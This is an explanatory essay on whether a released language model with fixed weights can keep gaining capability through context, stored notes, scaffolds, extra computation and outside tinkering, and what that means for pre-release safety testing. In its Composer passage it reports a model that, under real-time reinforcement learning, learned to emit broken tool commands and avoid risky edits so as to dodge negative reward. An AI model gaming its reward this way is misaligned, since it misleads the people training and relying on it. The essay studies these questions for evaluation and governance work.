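# Can a released AI model keep improving without further training, and what would that mean for release decisions?

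## What stays fixed and what changes after a model is released

A large language model, the kind of program used in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. Companies that build the most capable models test them before release, partly to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Those results apply to the model as it was when tested. After release, people connect it to new software, let it work longer on each task and give it files of notes to consult, and the resulting product may do things the tests didn't show.

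Researchers disagree about how much a released model can improve without further training. Some expect it to stay about as capable as it was at release. Others expect people to keep finding ways to get better results from it, or expect the products built on it to learn from their own work. The answer matters for release decisions, because test results that soon go out of date are a poor basis for them.

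### The model and the system around it

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine what it outputs for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. Training sets these numbers. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights when its output is wrong, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the same weights using chosen examples and rewards for good answers. The weights stay fixed once the developer stops training, and running the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change them.

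During inference, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is usually partly random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question, and a changed answer is weak evidence that anything about the model has changed.

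The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time. It includes the user's question, the earlier conversation, any standing instructions and any added files. The window can be large, and Anthropic offers one of a million tokens in its coding assistant, Claude Code. Only text inside the window can affect the output, and its effect can be great. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from this text alone, while the weights stay the same.

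A coding assistant also needs a scaffold (or harness), the software that runs the model in a loop. The scaffold puts the programmer's request into the context window, along with standing instructions and a list of tools, which are programs the model can call. The model may then output a command, for example to run the project's tests. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. This repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. Some scaffolds also keep an external memory, made up of notes or other files that are stored outside the weights and loaded again in later sessions.

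Regulators and researchers have drawn the line between model and system inconsistently. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the existing definitions and proposes that the model consists of the trained parameters (weights) and the architecture needed to use them. Standing instructions, databases searched for relevant documents, and the setting that controls how random the output is belong to the system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters.

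A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change. The deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, scaffold and memory, and it can change a good deal while the model stays frozen.

### Six months with one coding assistant

Suppose a company releases a coding assistant in January and keeps its weights fixed through June. Every month, a programmer asks it the same question about her team's project: why does the payment test fail? (The example adapts CodeBot, a fictional assistant in Fazl Barez's 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.)

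In January the assistant reads the code and blames a function that formats dates. The programmer replies that the test needs a local database running. Her correction is now in the context window, and the assistant uses it in its next answer. The following morning she opens a new session and asks again, and the assistant blames the date function again.

In February the team turns on external memory, which real products already have. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, and two kinds of file carry information between sessions: instructions that users write, and notes that Claude writes from corrections and discoveries. The scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes at the start of each session. So when the programmer asks her question in March, the model also receives a note about the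 database and answers correctly the first time. The weights are the same as in January, and only the input is different.

In April the company rebuilds the scaffold, adding a debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it line by line) and raising the default amount of computation per request. The assistant gets better at finding faults, even though the programmer's team has changed nothing.

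Such changes can also make a product worse, as they did in the best-documented case. Through March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works before it answers, from high to medium. On March 26, it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and most final answers to 100 or fewer. None of these changed the model's weights, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also reported.

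The instruction about length is the most informative of the three. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no regressions. Engineers later removed the lines of the standing instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The effect was small, but it came from only a sentence or two of text.

The servers around a model can also cause smaller changes. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a given model ID never change, but says it may update the software that routes requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content or the code that picks tokens. Any of these updates can slightly alter what users see.

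### Four levels of learning from use

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning (learning during use), plus a baseline with none. The levels differ in what experience can change.

| Level | What experience can alter | How long the change lasts | The assistant and the failing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change | Each request stands alone, and the date function gets the blame about equally often in January and June |
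| In-context | The context window | Until the session ends | The programmer's correction helps until she closes the session |
| Storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | The note about the database improves the answer in every later month |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the system's parts are connected | Across sessions | The correction alters the assistant itself, and no note is necessary |

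A system can work on several levels at once. Claude Code with its notes switched on is both in-context and storage-based.

Their notation makes the difference exact. Let x be the question and z the internal state of the system, which takes in everything that past use may have left behind: earlier messages, stored notes, the weights themselves. The system draws its answer from the distribution

p(· | z, x)

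which reads as "the probability of each possible answer, given state z and question x". Write z(s, t) for the state after turn t of session s, a turn being one exchange. After each turn the system updates z from the input it received, the output it gave and the feedback that came back. In a frozen system the update does nothing, so z(s, t) = z(0, 0) for every s and t, and the distribution of answers depends on x alone. Individual answers still vary by chance, but the odds stay put.

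For the programmer, x is the same sentence every month. In January, her correction changes z during the session, and z returns to its starting value when she opens a new one. From February on, z contains the note, and p(· | z, x) puts most of its probability on the database.

We can split z into two parts, w for the weights and m for everything else, so that the answer comes from p(· | w, m, x). A model is frozen if w is constant. This holds at both the in-context and storage-based levels, where only m changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues, however, apply "frozen" to whole systems and require both w and m to stay constant. An assistant with fixed weights and a growing file of notes contains a frozen model, but in their scheme it is a storage-based system. Despite its name, their parameter-based level also includes systems that rearrange their own scaffold during use, which they can do without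 changing any weights.

The table doesn't cover the April rebuild, because its levels classify what a system picks up from experience, and the debugger came from engineers. In the notation, they replaced one starting state with another. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out fine-tuning by users (further training on their own examples) and new versions from the developer for a similar reason. These are one-off, deliberate acts, and their paper is about adaptation that happens by itself. So a frozen model can end up in a more capable system either because people rebuild what surrounds it or because the system accumulates experience in m. A better score in June doesn't by itself show which of these happened, but the difference determines what a test in December could have found.

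### Three things "improvement" can mean

Some improvements come from drawing out an ability the model already had, which testers call elicitation. The debugger added in April made the assistant better at finding faults, but the same weights with the same debugger would have done as well on release day. In principle, testers can find this kind of improvement before release, since everything required already exists or could be built.

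In practice, the search for the best scaffold takes a long time. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, point out that a model's performance depends heavily on finding that scaffold, and that the developer may not find it in time. They add that the model may do more with resources that some users have and testers lack, such as classified data on software vulnerabilities or specialised hardware. Even a patient developer would miss these gains unless the owner of the data took part in the test.

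An ability can also become affordable. Suppose the assistant has a 5% chance of fixing a difficult bug on each attempt, that attempts are independent, and that the project's tests reliably show when a fix has worked. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 92% for fifty attempts. Few programmers will pay for fifty attempts if they cost $200 in January, but many will if the price falls to $10 by June. The assistant will seem to those programmers to have learned to fix the bug, but the model has not changed, and a tester with $200 would probably have seen the same result in December.

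A test can therefore also catch this kind of improvement if the testers spend more than ordinary users would at the time, but it cannot show when the price will fall. Goemans and colleagues report that developers have begun to replace the question of what a model can do with the more modest question of what somebody could get out of it with a certain budget in a certain time. That seems the better question, since an answer means little without a budget.

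The remaining kind is acquired from experience after release. The note about the payment test is an example, as would be notes on how to use a programming library that came out in March or a record of which repairs had failed on this project. No test of the December snapshot can show what the assistant does with information that did not exist in December. Testers could put a system through months of simulated use and watch what it picks up, but that tests how the system learns, and the result depends on how well the simulated experience matches the real one.

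Discovered and acquired abilities are harder to tell apart than these examples suggest. Suppose that by June the assistant's notes also contain the advice "run the tests before editing anything", and that this advice accounts for half of the improvement. The assistant wrote it after weeks of mistakes, which makes the ability look acquired, but any tester could have typed the same sentence into the instructions in December. A workable rule is to count an ability as new only if the text behind it depends on events after release. If somebody could have supplied the same text on release day, knowing only what people knew then, the system has elicited an ability it already had, and a better test would have found it.

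Few measurements separate what a system learned in use from what its model could already do. A score that rises with use reflects both. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure of gain from experience to isolate learning from prior ability.

### Where further training begins

A model has had further training if its weights change, however small the change and whoever makes it. This includes a user fine-tuning a model on her own examples. It also includes adapters, which are small sets of additional trained numbers that people attach to a model without changing the original ones. Sun and colleagues count adapters as part of the model because they are trained parameters that modify its computation and have no use on their own. Test-time training, where a system adjusts weights while it works on a problem, also counts. *Learning to Discover at Test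 Time* (2026) belongs to this research area.

There are practical reasons to draw the line at the weights. According to an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, someone can delete a stored document that turns out to be harmful, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. A model's abilities and its trained refusal of dangerous requests also depend on the same weights, so an update meant to improve one can weaken the other.

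Updating a model's weights may also produce improvements that changing its scaffold does not. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that improves itself in both ways. After weight updates, the model wrote code for graphics chips in ways that the original model never had with any scaffold the experimenters tried. An untested scaffold might have achieved the same result, but the finding is still a reason to treat the two sources of improvement separately.

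Composer, the coding model in the Cursor code editor, is the clearest documented case of a product that does learn through its weights. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process as it ran in early 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current model, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and uses these to calculate an adjustment to all the weights. It then tests the new version for significant regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. At that pace, Composer could go through about 870 sets of weights in the six months that the assistant in the running example kept the same set.

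The measured gains were modest. In a comparison on live users, Composer's code stayed in the project 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The retraining also had side effects. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid tool command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. At another point, it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Engineers noticed and corrected both behaviors. Tests of an earlier set of weights could not have shown them, because both arose from the retraining.

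Each version of Composer stays frozen for a few hours, and Cursor tests it before users get it, so even Composer is not the fully continual learner that Barez imagines, whose weights shift with every accepted or rejected suggestion. An earlier Cursor model, which suggests the programmer's next edit, had a shorter cycle of one and a half to two hours in 2025, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They noted that this was unusual, since most other companies released a new model every few months.

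More often, the weights change from one release to the next while the name stays the same. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of launch, each with new post-training. Its *Model Release Notes* record a change to the style and quality of GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026, also under the same name. A short name can also refer to different models on different platforms. According to Anthropic's documentation, "opus" in Claude Code selects Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud's platform and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's. A user who compares "the same model" in January and June may therefore be comparing two models. The comparison can show what a frozen model can do only if both runs used the same fixed version.

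## The case that a frozen model stays about as capable as it was

Skeptics think that if the weights stay the same from January to June, the coding assistant will be about as capable in June as it was in January. Nearly all of them accept that tools, notes and other things people build around the model can help, but they think the weights limit how much. They deny that a frozen model can keep getting better at its work the way a person does in a new job.

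### Employees improve on the job

The best-known version of this argument comes from Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. By June 2025 he had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools out of language models to tidy interview transcripts, choose clips to post and help draft essays. These tasks should suit a language model because they are short and consist entirely of language, but he rated the models five out of ten at them. His main complaint was that they didn't get better with practice. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. Rewriting a model's instructions produced nothing like the same improvement, and he concluded that you are "stuck with the abilities you get out of the box."

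Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. In August 2026, he strengthened the analogy in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, arguing that even an endless line of students could not write a text that would let the next one play well on the first try.

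The argument assumes that much of the skill in ordinary jobs, like playing an instrument, has to be learned through practice rather than reading. That seems right for judgments of taste, such as which clip will make people laugh, but much less so for facts and procedures. Every student in Patel's example is a beginner, whereas a model already knows a great deal, so a note only has to supply what is missing. For example, one sentence about a database was enough to fix the assistant's answer about the payment test.

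In Patel's experience, models could learn from his feedback but didn't reliably retain what they learned. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions were good, but the improvement vanished when the session ended. Claude Code sometimes undid an optimization they had worked out together because the reason for it was missing from the session summary.

Nathan Lambert built on that point in his reply in the newsletter Interconnects, calling continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He said nobody he knew had put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model could read. Everything he had published in the newsletter came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing context window, but he had never tried giving it all to a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, more bluntly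 blamed the trouble with the essays on a lack of skill in using the model, and said well-chosen examples would fix it. Lambert conceded that harder work, such as original research in biology, would take further training.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that models and people differ only in degree in how they learn on the job. Models are worse at judging whether they have done something well, and they need more examples to learn a lesson. He mostly proposes fixing this with further training, which can't help a frozen model. But he also thought that, for most useful tasks, weakness at learning on the job was not the main thing limiting models. If so, better scaffolds could add a lot even if Patel is right about learning.

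Patel took up the long-context reply in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. New employees often take six months to become useful, so why not fit those six months into the context window? One problem is memory. As a model reads, it keeps a working record of every token. For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, that record takes 320 kilobytes per token. Training stores far less. The model has 16 bits per weight and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which gives

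(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

or about 35 million times less. At 320 kilobytes per token, a window of a million tokens needs some 320 gigabytes, more than twice what the weights themselves take up. Patel adds that an hour of video uses about a million tokens, so a model that edits video would fill such a window in an hour.

These figures show that context takes a lot of memory, and engineers may well reduce that. Patel mentions newer designs that store less, and he doubts that architecture is the real bottleneck. His more important claim is that compressing experience into the weights turns it into skill, because a learner with limited storage has to keep the general lesson and drop the details. He supports this mainly by analogy with human memory, so it is plausible but far from established.

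Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also looks for evidence in how AI companies spend their money. They pay to train models to use web browsers and to build financial models in Excel. There would be little reason to do this if the models would soon pick up such skills at work. One answer is that teaching a common skill once costs less than having every customer's copy learn it, and Patel accepts this for browsers. But much of a job is specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook case for training a model. Patel replies that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. His point about jobs is good, but the spending is weaker evidence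 because it shows, at most, what companies expected in 2025.

Patel has since become much more optimistic about AI in general. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence (AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field) by 2030. He thinks AI systems will get there by doing AI research to build better successors. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still held that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. These positions are compatible because each new model can be far better than the last even if no single model improves much after release.

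His 2025 essay also contains a good test of his argument, which is whether an AI video editor would, after six months on the job, understand his preferences and his audience as deeply as a person would. He gave even odds that this would happen by 2032. It would refute his claim about frozen models only if the editor managed it with fixed weights and a file of notes, rather than through changes to its weights. Others expect a solution sooner, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called the problem "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

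### A century in a sealed box

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, tries to explain why notes should fail. He thinks people who propose longer context windows confuse keeping track of information with building knowledge. His example of real learning is AlphaZero, the 2017 program that taught itself board games. It started from random weights with no experts to copy, and it got better the longer it played.

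Byrnes borrows Amodei's image of a country of geniuses in a data center. He imagines giving the geniuses a virtual world to live in, sealing the data center and opening it after the equivalent of a hundred years. Human geniuses would have founded whole new sciences and schools of philosophy in that time. Byrnes thinks language models with fixed weights would not, however much context they had.

Byrnes bases this conclusion on a smaller case, in which a model's context window contains a huge textbook on a field of science unlike anything in its training data. He is confident that the model could not understand the field, criticize it or build on it. If he is right, the sealed models could not carry out a century of discovery, because that would require them to write many such textbooks, each building on the last.

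Byrnes argues that people who spend years in a new field, and programs like AlphaZero, learn by changing their own connections over millions of small steps. A frozen model would have to reach the same result using only the temporary values it computes from the text in its context window. He grants that it can manage a few steps, since researchers have shown that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, and that future models might match a country of geniuses sealed away for one minute. He does not think that letting the model reason at length in writing would overcome this limit.

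This argument assumes that a model can use a set of concepts fluently only if training has put nearly all of them into its weights. The best objection is that humanity also accumulates knowledge through text, since each generation starts out ignorant and learns by reading. One critic made a similar point to Byrnes, arguing that a system that filled a database with the contents of a thousand textbooks that no one had yet written would surely have learned something. But a student's brain changes over the years she spends reading, while a frozen model has to take in the textbook afresh every session. The objection works only if a model can become fluent by reading without any change to its weights, which Byrnes denies.

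Researchers could test the premise now. They could invent a formal theory with its own concepts, write a textbook on it with some deliberate errors, and ask a frozen model to find the errors and prove something new. If the model did this well for a theory that was really unlike its training data, the result would refute the premise.

Patel reports that an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. That is much longer than a minute, and solving it took much more than keeping track of information. But Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems can find profound new fields of mathematics. The AI worked in a field that people had already built, with concepts it could have learned in training. Byrnes says he is not arguing that language models are stupid. His claim is about concepts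 that models don't have, so it isn't settled by a result that shows how far they can go with the ones they do.

### Chess from a rulebook

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online post, proposes that long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation could substitute for changes to the weights. A critic in the discussion replied that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context, but can't learn to play like the best humans from a similar amount of experience. A defender responded that Claude can already play a made-up game to some extent from written rules and a few examples. If Claude wrote down its mistakes and the reasons for them, the defender argued, a new session could load the notes and play better, and the process could continue.

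How far a frozen model could keep improving depends on what it can usefully write in a note. A note can hold advice such as "Don't bring the queen out early", but the critic's premise is that mastery consists largely of skills that nobody can usefully write down to look up later, such as seeing at a glance that a chess position is dangerous. The critic admits that in-context learning could be enough in principle, and argues only that models have not been getting closer to that as they have grown. The critic's examples, Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025, so the argument may not hold for newer models.

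A frozen model that can run code could also get around the objection by writing a program that searches many moves ahead, testing it and saving it with its notes. The system would then play well, even though the model itself was no better at evaluating positions. A release decision should depend on what the system can do. This workaround applies only to tasks that a program can do, and nobody knows how to write a short program that picks funny clips.

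A new game would be a better test than real chess, because training data is full of chess. The test would also forbid the model to write programs. The objection would fail if a frozen model with notes matched strong human players after playing as many games as they had, but it would hold if the model stopped improving soon after mastering the rules.

### The base model as the main constraint

Policymakers can ask whether testing a model before release remains the best safeguard without first settling these questions about learning. Goemans and colleagues think such testing is becoming less effective, but they also present the opposing argument, that scaffolds and extra computation can only bring out what the base model (the model with nothing built around it) makes possible. The most impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. One was Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which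 gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. They add that simple tools help less as models improve, while elaborate scaffolds can help more when the model is strong. If the strongest models gain the most, regulators can cover most of the danger by monitoring those models.

The argument assumes that a weaker model with an excellent scaffold will not catch up with a stronger one on dangerous tasks. The demonstrations give this only limited support, because engineers who want an impressive result choose the best model they can get, and their success doesn't show that a weaker one would have failed. Goemans and colleagues reply that the frontier is not the only concern. As cheaper models improve and instructions for building scaffolds spread, more people can do dangerous things,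 even if the most capable system is still built on a frontier model.

Another problem with the argument is that if elaborate scaffolds help the strongest models most, a test with an ordinary scaffold underestimates those models most. The weights may set a ceiling, but the test measures only what the model can do with one scaffold. The argument therefore supports testing the base model, but gives little reason to rely on the result for long. Its premise would fail if weaker models with better scaffolds or more computation regularly outperformed stronger ones at, say, finding software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite early cases on ordinary benchmarks, including a small Qwen model that kept up with OpenAI's o3-mini.

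### Large gains without open-ended learning

Someone can accept everything Patel and Byrnes say about learning and still expect a released model to improve a good deal. Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have gone away. He meant this as a low figure, in response to the Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken, who expected white-collar work to be automated within five years even if progress stalled. But Patel's estimate still allows for existing models to take over a great many jobs once people had built the right tools and collected the right data.

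In the earlier notation, w is the weights and m is everything else. Let C(w, m) be how well the system does on some task. Testers measure C(w, m₀), where m₀ is the setup they happened to use. Let C*(w) be the best result that any setup could get from those weights, leaving out setups that simply call a stronger model. Patel and Byrnes argue that experience stored in m cannot keep raising performance forever, so C*(w) is a real ceiling. Their arguments don't show that C(w, m₀) is close to C*(w).

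Suppose the assistant fixes 40% of difficult bugs when its developer tests it in December. A debugger raises this to 55% in April, and notes about the project raise it to 65% by June. After that, there is nothing useful left to add to the notes, so the rate stays at 65% for good. If fixing bugs were a dangerous ability and the developer had promised stronger safeguards at 60%, the assistant would have passed that level within six months of release, even though it is not an open-ended learner. Better testing in December could have revealed the 55% rate, but not the 65% rate if the notes recorded things that happened only after release.

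## The case that people keep getting more out of a frozen model

After a developer finishes training a model, many other people start working out how to use it. Some researchers expect them to keep finding better instructions, tools and scaffolds, so the same weights do more over time. These researchers can accept that the weights limit what the model can do, but they think its performance in pre-release tests falls well below that limit and that people outside the company will close much of the gap.

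### Measuring improvements in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave the first systematic account of this view. They collected published results on what they call post-training enhancements, meaning techniques that improve a model after its initial training, and sorted them into five kinds:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a calculator or a web browser.
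- Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for example by adding solved examples.
- Scaffolding enhancements are programs that structure the model's reasoning or let it act as an agent.
- Solution-choice enhancements generate many answers and pick one.
- Data enhancements produce better examples for fine-tuning.

The published results were hard to compare because they came from different tests. Ten extra points on a mathematics exam may be worth more or less than ten on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a test, and an enhancement raises its score to p*. Let C′ be the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*. Then

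compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their examples is chain-of-thought prompting, which shows a model a few worked solutions so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this helped the version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights more than moving to the version with 540 billion weights did. Both versions had trained on 780 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the tokens cancel:

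C′ / C ≈ (540 × 780) / (62 × 780) ≈ 8.7

which Davidson and colleagues round to 9.

Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Any fine-tuning they needed typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. Fine-tuning is done only once, but many enhancements also use more compute for every answer. For example, an agent called LATS writes code, tests it, reflects on what went wrong and tries other approaches. LATS running on GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a set of short programming problems. GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so the gain was more than 10. But LATS could try five options at each of eight steps and called the model twice for each, so it took about 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 times as much compute to run. Few companies would pay for that on every chatbot question, but the expense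 would be small for someone who needs a single working piece of attack code.

Davidson and colleagues stress that their estimates are rough. They ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who publish an enhancement tend to choose tests on which it does well. The larger PaLM was also trained on too little text for its size, which made the smaller one look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting with a different family of models and mostly less mathematical tests, they got values between 1.2 and 2 for almost every test. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later extended the measure to let the gain vary with the scale of training. Numbers from PaLM are therefore a poor guide to a model trained in 2026.

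### What remains when the weights stay fixed

Many of these enhancements involve further training, so they tell us little about a frozen model. Of the sixteen techniques that Davidson and colleagues summarize, eleven needed training of some kind. These include every data enhancement and all three tool enhancements, because models at the time had to learn how to call a calculator or a browser. The solution-choice techniques relied on fine-tuning too, mostly to produce a model that could judge answers. Davidson and colleagues give no costs for Parsel, a scaffold that splits programming problems into smaller functions. The other four techniques needed no training at all:

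| Technique | What it does | Estimated gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Adds solved examples to the input | About 2 on some tests, over 26 on another | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Gets the model to write out its reasoning | About 9 on several tests, but mostly 1.2 to 2 in the second estimate | Up to 10 times |
| Tree of thoughts | Proposes several next steps, rates them and searches among them | Not estimated | About 100 times |
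| Agents such as LATS | Let the model act, check the results and try again | Over 10 on short programming problems | About 80 times |

Drawing more samples also leaves the weights alone. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, had already gone through fine-tuning when its makers varied how many candidate programs it wrote. A version with 300 million weights did better with a million candidates than a version with 9 billion weights did with a thousand. By itself, then, a thousandfold increase in sampling was worth more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. (AlphaCode could discard most bad candidates by running them on example tests, which is not possible for every task.)

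Since 2023, training has come to include some of what people used to add afterward. Developers now train models to call tools in general, so connecting a new one, like the debugger in April, needs no fine-tuning. They also train models to reason at length, so the effects of asking a model to think step by step will not surprise them. Goemans and colleagues think that standard tools and prompting schemes have become so common that they no longer change how dangerous a model is. If so, any surprises would have to come from less familiar methods.

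Davidson and colleagues expected more such discoveries, but more in some areas than in others. They called picking the most common of many answers a possible "one time gain", because the trick is obvious and may be hard to improve on. Agents seemed to have more room to improve, since LATS had already overtaken several earlier designs. The team also suspected that combining enhancements gives less than the product of the separate gains, and left open whether the total has a ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency about threefold a year. Because that figure includes synthetic training data, it does not measure how fast a frozen model improves.

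### How the same weights can do more

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) explains why a simple program, or scaffold, can add so much to a model that stays the same. For example, a model might only be able to identify whether a one-way road leads directly from one town to another. To find out whether a longer route exists, a scaffold can keep a list of the towns reached so far, use the model to find the roads out of each one, add any new towns and repeat until the list stops growing. A route exists if the destination is on the final list.

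Gai and colleagues prove that a model with a fixed number of layers cannot answer the route question by itself for every map, even if it first writes a short chain of reasoning whose length grows only with the logarithm of the map's size. The proof assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed conjecture. It is roughly that circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot solve every problem that a program with very little memory could solve by lucky guessing. The result complicates the objection that scaffolds only bring out what the base model makes possible, because the model can answer every question about a single road but cannot answer the route question by itself for every map.

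Gai and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. A scaffold that ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 85 times and combined its attempts solved 43.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems. After they trained the same model on records of these runs, it solved only about 36% in a single pass. A larger model trained on the records closed the gap. In a simpler arithmetic experiment, a longer chain of reasoning was enough to close it, so models that already reason at length may gain less from this kind of scaffold.

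A poor scaffold can also keep a model from finding information it needs. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on questions that required two searches. One question depended on who had produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold effectively repeated its first search, so in 128 attempts it never found the page on the producer, George Litto. A revised scaffold searched for a name that had come up in the first search. It found the page in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122. A tester with only the original scaffold could easily have concluded that the model couldn't answer the question.

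Gains on tasks that a frozen model could not already solve may be uncommon. On a test of legal judgment, Kim and colleagues found that 21 of the 25 percentage points gained came from tasks the model could already solve some of the time.

### Computation, systems and restricted assets

Goemans and colleagues of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI updated the argument in June 2026. They classify gains by what people add to the model.

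Inference gain comes from spending more computation on each task. The Qwen model that kept up with o3-mini, for example, had only 4 billion weights and used a technique called recursive self-aggregation to get more out of the extra computation.

Systems gain comes from better instructions, tools and scaffolds. In autumn 2025, for instance, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for a cyber espionage campaign. Goemans and colleagues also count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as systems gain, but a strictly frozen model cannot be fine-tuned.

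Asset gain comes from restricted data and hardware that some users have and testers lack. A government laboratory, for example, might give a model its unpublished data on enhanced pathogens. The owners of such assets rarely let outsiders measure the results, so the size of the gain is mostly guesswork. Goemans and colleagues suggest it could be large, citing Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialized data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. But the gains of that size in Davidson and colleagues' survey came from fine-tuned models. The closest match to the claim is Minerva, which Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of their own estimates for it were implausibly high. Nobody has shown that a frozen model would gain nearly as much from the same material in its context window.

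### Whether a developer can see it coming

Goemans and colleagues conclude that developers cannot predict every way people will use their models. The main reasons to think so are that many more people search for improvements outside the company than inside it, some of the tools and data they will use don't exist yet, and a good scaffold is easy to copy once somebody publishes it.

The best example of outsiders getting better results from a frozen model than its developer comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. According to ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. Poetiq, a small company, raised the score to 54% at about $31 per puzzle by building a scaffold that repeatedly criticized and revised the model's answers. Poetiq did no fine-tuning, according to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup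 just crushed Google’s Gemini 3*. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reported that Google's own enhanced version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45% at $77 per puzzle, more than twice Poetiq's price.

This task suited a scaffold. ARC Prize notes that methods like Poetiq's need a way to check answers, and each puzzle comes with examples that a proposed solution has to fit. Searching for software flaws is similar, because a scaffold can check whether a program crashes. Many steps in making a biological weapon can only be checked in a laboratory, so a scaffold would probably help less there.

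A simple calculation shows why numbers favor outsiders in general. Suppose the developer tries N scaffolds before release, outsiders try M afterwards, and every attempt is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the best one comes from outside is then

M / (M + N)

which is 90% if the developer makes 100 attempts and outsiders make 900. If each of the developer's attempts is worth ten of theirs, the chance falls to 900/1,900, or about 47%. The developer's skill therefore matters a good deal. Poetiq's result shows that outsiders can win, but not that they usually do.

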